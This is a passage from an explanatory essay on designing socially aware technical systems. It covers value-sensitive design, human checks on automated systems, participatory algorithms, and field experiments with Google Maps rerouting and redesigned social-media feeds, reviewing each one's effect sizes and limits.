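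In Pitt and colleagues' simulations, institutions that followed these principles lasted longer and kept more members. The members, however, were programs, which accept sanctions because they are written to. Bourazeri, Pitt and colleagues involved people through a game called Meet the Meter. Players have to complete tasks with particular electrical appliances, but if everyone switches on at once, the system overloads and cuts out. They arrange their turns through the game's social network, which also shows how one person's small action helped to prevent a power cut.

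This is an example of what FuturICT calls collective awareness, a shared understanding of a situation that no single member can see in full. In the Canadian experiment with electric cars, however, central scheduling was enough to avoid shadow peaks. Self-government therefore has to offer more than a flat load, such as rules that members think are fair. A game cannot test this properly, because losing has no real consequences for the players' daily lives. The fishers and farmers Ostrom studied also depended on one another for years, whereas neighbours who share a battery can usually buy power from the grid.

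### Values as requirements

Monitoring of this kind conflicts with privacy, since a detailed record of electricity use shows when people sleep, cook and go away. Since the 1990s, Batya Friedman, an information scientist at the University of Washington, and colleagues have developed a method for handling such conflicts called value-sensitive design. Designers first work out which values are at stake and for whom, including people who never use the system but are affected by it. They then study how those people view these values, and examine which technical choices help or harm each one. They go back and forth between these tasks while the system is still easy to change.

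The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, one of Ferscha's co-authors, wants designers to turn values into requirements that an engineer can check. A Dutch law on smart meters is an example of doing this too late. In 2009 the upper house of parliament refused to make the meters compulsory, largely because frequent readings would reveal too much about life at home, and the government had to change the law so that households could refuse them. FuturICT likewise proposes putting values at the core of a system's architecture, not treating them as "add-ons".

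For the shared battery, "respect privacy" could become the requirement that no one can tell from the data when a household is at home. A meter that sends a reading every 15 minutes does not meet this requirement. A meter that adds up the evening's use itself and sends only the total comes much closer, and the neighbours can still see who took too much. Totalling the data in the meter is the most practical reply to the objection about surveillance, but it works only if the designers know in advance what they need to learn from the data. A system intended to discover new social patterns cannot discard its raw data so easily.

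Someone still has to choose a system's values. In Lämmer's Dresden simulation, each bus or tram counted as a column of fifteen cars, a number that determines whose time matters more. Fifteen may be too low for a tram carrying 150 passengers at rush hour, and it is too high for an empty bus at midnight. Pitt uses the term "design contractualism" for designers making such moral judgements openly and writing them into the system. That is better than hiding the judgements, but the designers still make them. On the question of who may specify a system's values, FuturICT proposes that architectures should support pluralism and diversity. But a junction can use only one number at a time, so the most a city can do is publish it and let people contest it.

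### Slowing down and asking a person

Ferscha and colleagues drew some of their ideas from a three-year consultation of about 240 researchers. One contributor, the computer scientist Paul Lukowicz, proposed emergency "slow down and ask human" mechanisms to stop a system from accelerating a crisis. The proposal appears only as a phrase in a list of research challenges, but markets already have mechanisms for slowing down. The five-second pause on 6 May 2010 slowed trading, though no particular person was consulted.

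A person can only stop a faulty automated system if they expect the system's question, understand it and have the authority to intervene. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, sent out millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Before the market opened, the firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails were not designed as urgent alerts and nobody acted on them.

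They also need time. Suppose a shop's pricing program asks for approval of every price change above 10 per cent. On a normal day it makes 100 requests, which one employee can review in under three and a half hours at two minutes each. If a supplier suddenly raises its prices and the program makes 3,000 requests, reviewing them would take 100 hours. Approval requests tend to peak in a crisis, when a hurried employee is most likely to approve everything. People also lean towards a machine's answer in calmer conditions, as they did in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment.

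The designer therefore has to decide what the system does while it waits. A stock exchange can stop trading for five minutes with little harm, and a shop can keep its old prices for a day or two. A traffic light can't stop in the same way, because a red light for everyone would itself cause a jam. Lämmer and Helbing's second rule needs no human intervention, since it automatically overrides the priorities whenever a queue grows too long. An automatic limit like this suits a system that can't stop, if someone can define a dangerous state in advance.

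### Letting the people affected write the rules

Participation is the usual answer to who should choose the values, and some researchers have built it into a working algorithm. In 2019 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published WeBuildAI, a method they tried with a food charity in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, whose volunteers collect surplus food from shops and deliver it to organisations that feed people. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of their own preferences about who should get the food, partly by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. The models then vote on where each donation goes.

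The vote gives points for each place in a ranking. Suppose three models rank a nearby shelter, a distant food pantry in a poorer area and a church.

| Model | Shelter | Pantry | Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Staff member | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Recipient organisation | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The pantry gets the food, although the volunteer who has to drive there ranked it last. If the volunteer's vote counted double, the shelter would win by five points to four. Participation therefore moves the choice of values to an earlier stage, when somebody decides who votes and how much each vote counts.

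Lee and colleagues reported that participants felt their models represented their beliefs, and that the resulting algorithm distributed the food more fairly. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity had been making decisions. But the group was small, and its members already cared about the charity. Drivers on a motorway or users of a social media platform share no such commitment, and those with the most time or the strongest opinions would probably dominate a similar process.

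Participation also depends on people understanding what they are voting on. Anind Dey, a computer scientist who contributed to the consultation that Ferscha and colleagues describe, argued that users should be able to ask why a system took one action instead of another. Lämmer's lights would meet this standard fairly well, since a city can explain two intervals more easily than the twenty or more settings of a conventional control. A model with millions of parameters would meet it poorly, even if many people had voted on its training.

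### Awareness in the machine or in the designers

Later frameworks disagree about where the awareness should be. In 2017 a group of computer scientists proposed "socially sensitive" systems, which would model the social life around them and act on the model. Designers would specify a group's values, relationships and organisation, including who holds which role. Because these change, the system would also help redesign itself while it runs. This proposal goes further than FuturICT's three abilities and makes the objection about steering more serious. A system that can revise its own rules according to its model of a community's values could drift away from what the members want, and its own records might not reveal the drift. The proposal remains a framework, with no working system.

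Baranauskas, Pereira and Bonacin (2024), in *Socially Aware Systems Design*, use nearly the same name for a different idea, that the design process should be socially aware, with its participants considering how technology and society shape each other as they work. They illustrate the framework with systems they have designed in various settings. It needs no sensors, so it avoids the surveillance problem. However, it can't respond to changes after the design work ends, and such changes are common in systems that adapt to their users every day.

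Recent proposals apply the demand for community benefit to AI. In 2025 Karolina Stańczak and colleagues argued that developers cannot specify in advance everything a language model should do, just as no contract covers every eventuality. They suggested learning from how societies cope with incomplete contracts, and giving people more say in how models behave. Another 2025 proposal, by Joe Edelman, Ryan Lowe and colleagues, calls for "full-stack alignment", in which both AI and the institutions that use it must serve people's values. A model that follows its owner's instructions perfectly can still harm other people, for example by helping a bank set interest rates that push borrowers into default.

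## Do systems redesigned for their social effects do better?

Most designs for socially aware systems exist only on paper or in simulations. Since 2024, though, researchers have tried redesigned route advice and feeds on people in everyday life. Most of the gains were small, and one redesign that hid abusive posts left its users more anxious and depressed.

### Google reroutes traffic in ten cities

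FuturICT wanted navigation services to account for what happens once everyone follows their advice. Google has tested a modest version of this. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes the experiment, which the company published in *Nature Cities*. In each of ten large US cities, the researchers picked about 100 regularly congested stretches of road and increased the penalty Google Maps gave them when comparing routes. When a trip would have crossed one of these stretches, the app recommended an alternative if one took about as long on similar kinds of road.

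The narrow and wide roads from the section on traffic show why this can help. Left to themselves, all 1,000 drivers take the narrow road and spend 10 minutes on it. If the app moves 20 of them to the wide road, those 20 still spend 10 minutes, but the other 980 spend only 9.8 minutes. Each of the 20 could save 12 seconds by ignoring the app, though few would notice so small a difference.

The real change affected fewer than 2 per cent of observed trips. It ran for six months as a switchback experiment, with the new software on for a whole city on some days and off on others. On the chosen stretches, speeds rose by about 2 per cent and the rate of fuel use fell by 0.5 to 1.0 per cent. On all the roads the change affected, including those that took the extra traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35 per cent, enough to shorten a half-hour drive by about six seconds. In the morning and afternoon peaks,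 speeds on these roads rose by 0.5 per cent.

This design avoids the main weakness of Google's simulation of Salt Lake City, which counted only the drivers who received the advice. The researchers measured whole roads, so their results include drivers without the app. Ten cities over six months give roughly 1,800 city-days to compare. If the days strictly alternated, each day of the week fell equally often on both sides of the comparison over a fortnight, because a week has an odd number of days.

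Daily switching cannot show what would happen if Google made the change permanent. A faster motorway attracts drivers who used to avoid it or stay at home, but their habits take months to change, so some of the gain could disappear later. Carryover causes a smaller error by understating the gain, because drivers who discover a good alternative on a day with the new software may keep using it on the other days.

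Rerouting more trips might bring larger gains. Çolak, Lima and González, in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, modelled a central routing scheme and found that a moderate regard for the social good was enough to save significant time. But theory reviewed by Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, puts a limit on the gains if travel times rise in a straight line with traffic. Drivers who choose their own routes then take at most a third more time in total than they would under the best possible routing. The narrow and wide roads reach that limit, with 10 minutes against 7.5. Real roads slow down more sharply as they fill, so the difference can be larger.

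Carissimo and colleagues also simulated drivers who learn by trial and error in the road network from Braess's paradox. A recommender chose which signal each driver saw, and when the signals were well chosen, the drivers settled on the pattern that was best for all of them, although nobody controlled their choices. But the theory the researchers review implies that selfish drivers who already know every travel time would end up in the same jam whatever anyone recommended. Google's method therefore depends on drivers trusting the app. Trusting it is easy while a detour adds only seconds to their trip, but would become harder if it added minutes.

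### Who gets the diverted traffic?

In Atlanta, the new software moved traffic off the central highway and onto a larger number of roads, mostly around the edge of the region, each of which became slightly busier. This partly reverses the concentration of traffic that Cornacchia and colleagues found in their simulations of ordinary navigation services. People who live beside the highway probably benefit, while people near the outer roads are probably somewhat worse off.

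Google's rule that alternatives must use similar kinds of road should keep most motorway traffic out of residential streets like Leonia's. But speed and fuel use matter mainly to drivers, and measuring them leaves out noise, the safety of children walking to school, and whether residents can get out of their own drives. Loupia (2026) reported an extreme case in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*. Google Maps wrongly showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed and sent its traffic down a single-track road, and people in three villages could not leave their homes. The error had nothing to do with the experiment, but an average over drivers would have hidden most of the harm.

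Arora and Kreidieh say that the outer roads maintained higher speeds even with more vehicles on them. Their summary gives no separate figure for the change in speed on those roads, so the average gain of 0.35 per cent could include slower traffic on some of them.

Google ran the experiment, so it chose the cities, the stretches of road and the outcomes to measure. It picked cities partly for their congestion, which is sensible for a first test, but the result may not carry over to quieter places. The affected towns did not choose the penalties. A city could reasonably ask to see the list of 100 stretches and the roads that receive the diverted traffic, much as it could publish the weight its traffic lights give to a tram.

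### Five other ways to rank a feed

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, whose recruitment troubles were described earlier, has since published its results. Its team, led by Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and including Budak, randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of five new ranking algorithms or to a control group. A browser extension sent the text of their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds to a server, which reordered, replaced or added posts. The control group's feeds went through the same server unchanged. The extension delayed everyone's feeds by one to two seconds, so the delay cannot explain differences between the groups.

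The algorithms worked as follows.

- **Bridging** moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- **Bridging, less toxic** did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- **Challenging stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with ideologically surprising posts, such as a prominent conservative expressing support for a Democrat.
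- **Diverse approval** replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
- **Added news** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with a mix of political leanings, up to 15 per cent of the feed.

The table shows each algorithm's effect compared with the control group. The polarization index combines people's warmth towards each party with how comfortable they are having friends who support it, and a negative figure means less polarization. The experience index covers experiences such as learning something useful or seeing something upsetting, and a negative figure means a worse experience. A dagger marks a P value below 0.05.

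| Algorithm | Polarization (standard deviations) | Experience (standard deviations) | Minutes a day on X | Minutes a day on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 | −0.30 |
| Bridging, less toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | +0.48† | −0.37† |
| Challenging stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | +0.36† | −0.46† |
| Diverse approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51† | +0.06 |
| Added news | −0.044† | −0.068† | +0.19 | −0.38† |
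| All five together | −0.027† | −0.038† | +0.32† | −0.37† |

The fall in polarization is tiny. The average person with a new feed would be less polarized than about 51 per cent of the control group. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, from about 40. The team compares this with two and a half years of the long-term rise in polarization in the United States.

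On its own, the evidence for this fall is also weaker than the sample size suggests. The P value for the combined result is about 0.02, and the team had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If the new feeds had no effect on anything, at least one of the ten outcomes would have a P value this low about one time in five. The team finds it encouraging that the estimates for all five algorithms were in the same direction, but all five were compared with the same control group, so a chance shift in that group would have moved all the estimates together.

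An experiment by Piccardi and colleagues makes the Challenge's result more convincing. They moved hostile posts down the feed on X and found that people warmed to the other party by 2.1 points. But the two effects are less alike than the figures make them look. In the Challenge, about half of the narrowing in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties came from their feeling cooler towards their own, so their warming towards the other party was probably under one point.

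Well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party and support for political violence did not change detectably. Even the people who saw extra news were no better at telling true headlines from false ones. People's experience worsened, and though this effect was also slight, its P value of about 0.002 makes it the firmer of the two survey findings. The algorithm that added news reduced polarization most and also worsened experience most. The team suggests that news about the other side may be unpleasant to read, and admits that it did not go through a cycle of testing its algorithms with users before the launch.

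### Dropout, desktops and the missing writers

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and 3,739 answered the last survey, in January 2025. Dropout was about the same in every group, so it does not spoil the comparison, but the results come from unusually patient users. The team says the experiment lasted six months, but the new feeds started between early September and late October, so the last survey measured opinions after roughly three to four months.

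The extension did not work on phones, and participants only had to do 30 per cent of their social media use on a desktop computer. If the effect grew in proportion to exposure, someone at that minimum would have shown less than a third of the full effect. Even then, the full effect would be no more than about 0.09 standard deviations.

*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, argues that a platform would see more change if it adopted such an algorithm for everyone. The algorithm would reach phones, less polarized people would share less polarizing posts, and journalists, politicians and influencers would start writing for the new ranking.

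The point about phones is simple arithmetic, but the effect on writers could be good or bad. The team had planned to reward nuance, then dropped that part of the score because the software mostly measured comment length. If a platform had launched the score with that part included, writers would have learned to write longer comments. This is Goodhart's law again, and any score for "bridging" language is open to the same problem. Only scattered readers had the new feeds, so the experiment can't show either this problem or the benefit the team hopes for.

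### Hiding toxic posts

A simpler idea is to remove the worst posts. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) tested this for six weeks on Facebook, X and Reddit, with a browser extension that hid posts and comments without telling users what it was doing. The extension used Perspective, the Google Jigsaw software that also scored posts for two of the Challenge's algorithms. It hid any text that Perspective predicted more than a third of people would call toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone out of a discussion.

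The researchers had reasons to expect either result. A feed without abuse might make the world seem kinder, which should make people feel better. But a quarrel in the comments shows readers that other people are around and care about the same things, and other people's bad behaviour lets readers think well of themselves. Losing either effect might make people feel worse.

The filter made its users feel worse. On standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, their symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations compared with the control group (P = 0.003). That is 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1.0 on a 27-point depression scale. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Users did not come to believe that others were fairer or more generous.

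Half of the control group had a version of the extension that hid posts at random, at about the same rate, and their mental health did not change. The harm therefore came from hiding toxic posts in particular, not from hiding posts in general. It was concentrated among people who mostly used Facebook (0.17) or X (0.21), while those who mostly used Reddit, where people follow topics more than friends, were hardly affected (0.01). It was also larger for people whose feeds came mainly from personal accounts. Most of the removed toxic political posts whose side could be identified came from the user's own side.

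The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The researchers analysed 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, and the plausible range is about 0.05 to 0.25 standard deviations. They report that the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. If everyone's symptoms had shifted by 0.15 standard deviations along a bell curve, that share could have risen by only about 6 or 7 points. Either the filter affected people near the cutoff most or chance exaggerated the 12-point figure, so the average effect is safer to use. The researchers added questions about loneliness only after the first of two survey rounds had largely finished, so the loneliness result is based on fewer people.

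The Challenge's less toxic ranking moved insults down the feed without deleting them. Its effect on well-being was almost exactly zero, and the range of the estimate rules out a fall of more than about 0.05 standard deviations. This study and the one that hid posts used different questionnaires, so comparing them is not a clean test of moving posts against hiding them. Still, the result suggests that a platform can make abuse less prominent without cutting people off from their friends' arguments.

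Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues propose something similar. A platform could label a toxic post and let the user decide whether to open it, or be more lenient with posts from friends than from influencers and institutions. They also stress that their result covers only the person reading the feed. Hate speech has been linked to violence against minorities, and removing it may protect people who never see the post. The harm to readers, valued at their own incomes, came to about $158 each over the trial, but nobody has made a comparable estimate of the benefit to everyone else.

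### Who would pay, and who would adopt

The table adds the Canadian trial of centrally scheduled car charging, which avoided the new peaks that cheap night-time rates had created.

| Redesign | What it aimed at | Main effect | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's rerouting | Less traffic on about 100 congested stretches per city | Speeds up 2% there and 0.35% on all affected roads | Rerouted drivers, slightly, and people along the roads that take the traffic |
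| Five new feeds | Less hostility between parties, or better-informed users | Polarization down 0.03 standard deviations | Users, whose experience worsened slightly, and platforms that lose their time |
| Toxicity filter | Less abuse in the feed | Anxiety and depression up 0.15 standard deviations | Users |
| Central charging | Lower peaks on the local grid | No shadow peaks | Car owners, who give up choosing when to charge |

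The charging and rerouting trials had an easier task than the feeds. They aimed to spread out a physical load that engineers can measure directly, and could do so without asking people to change what they wanted. The feeds were designed to influence feelings, using software that estimates from a text how readers will react.

Google would lose little by adopting its own redesign, because the alternative routes take about as long. But according to Arora and Kreidieh, none of the leading navigation apps yet routes drivers for the benefit of the whole system. One obstacle is that drivers without the app gain as much from an emptier motorway as those with it, so a small service that sent its users on detours would be helping its rivals' customers. Google has enough users to shift traffic by itself, so it has the most to gain in reputation and the most influence over which neighbourhoods get the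 diverted traffic.

For the feeds, the answer depends on the platform. The Challenge's participants averaged about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook in a desktop browser, 3 on X and under 2 on Reddit, so the new algorithms cut time on Facebook by roughly 7 per cent and on Reddit by 11, and raised it on X by 11. The team does not know why X differed. The claim that polarization can fall without reducing engagement holds for X, but Facebook's owner would consider 7 per cent a serious loss. The gain on X also depends on the choice of algorithm, since diverse approval cut time there by half a minute a day.

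Part of the team is now building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let people on Bluesky and related apps choose such feeds. This avoids having to persuade a large company. But people who seek out a less divisive feed are probably not the ones whose feeds divide them most, and a service that only volunteers use will not change what politicians write.

A regulator could instead require a redesign, for example under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers risks to users' mental well-being. Under that law, a regulator might well start by ordering platforms to hide toxic posts.
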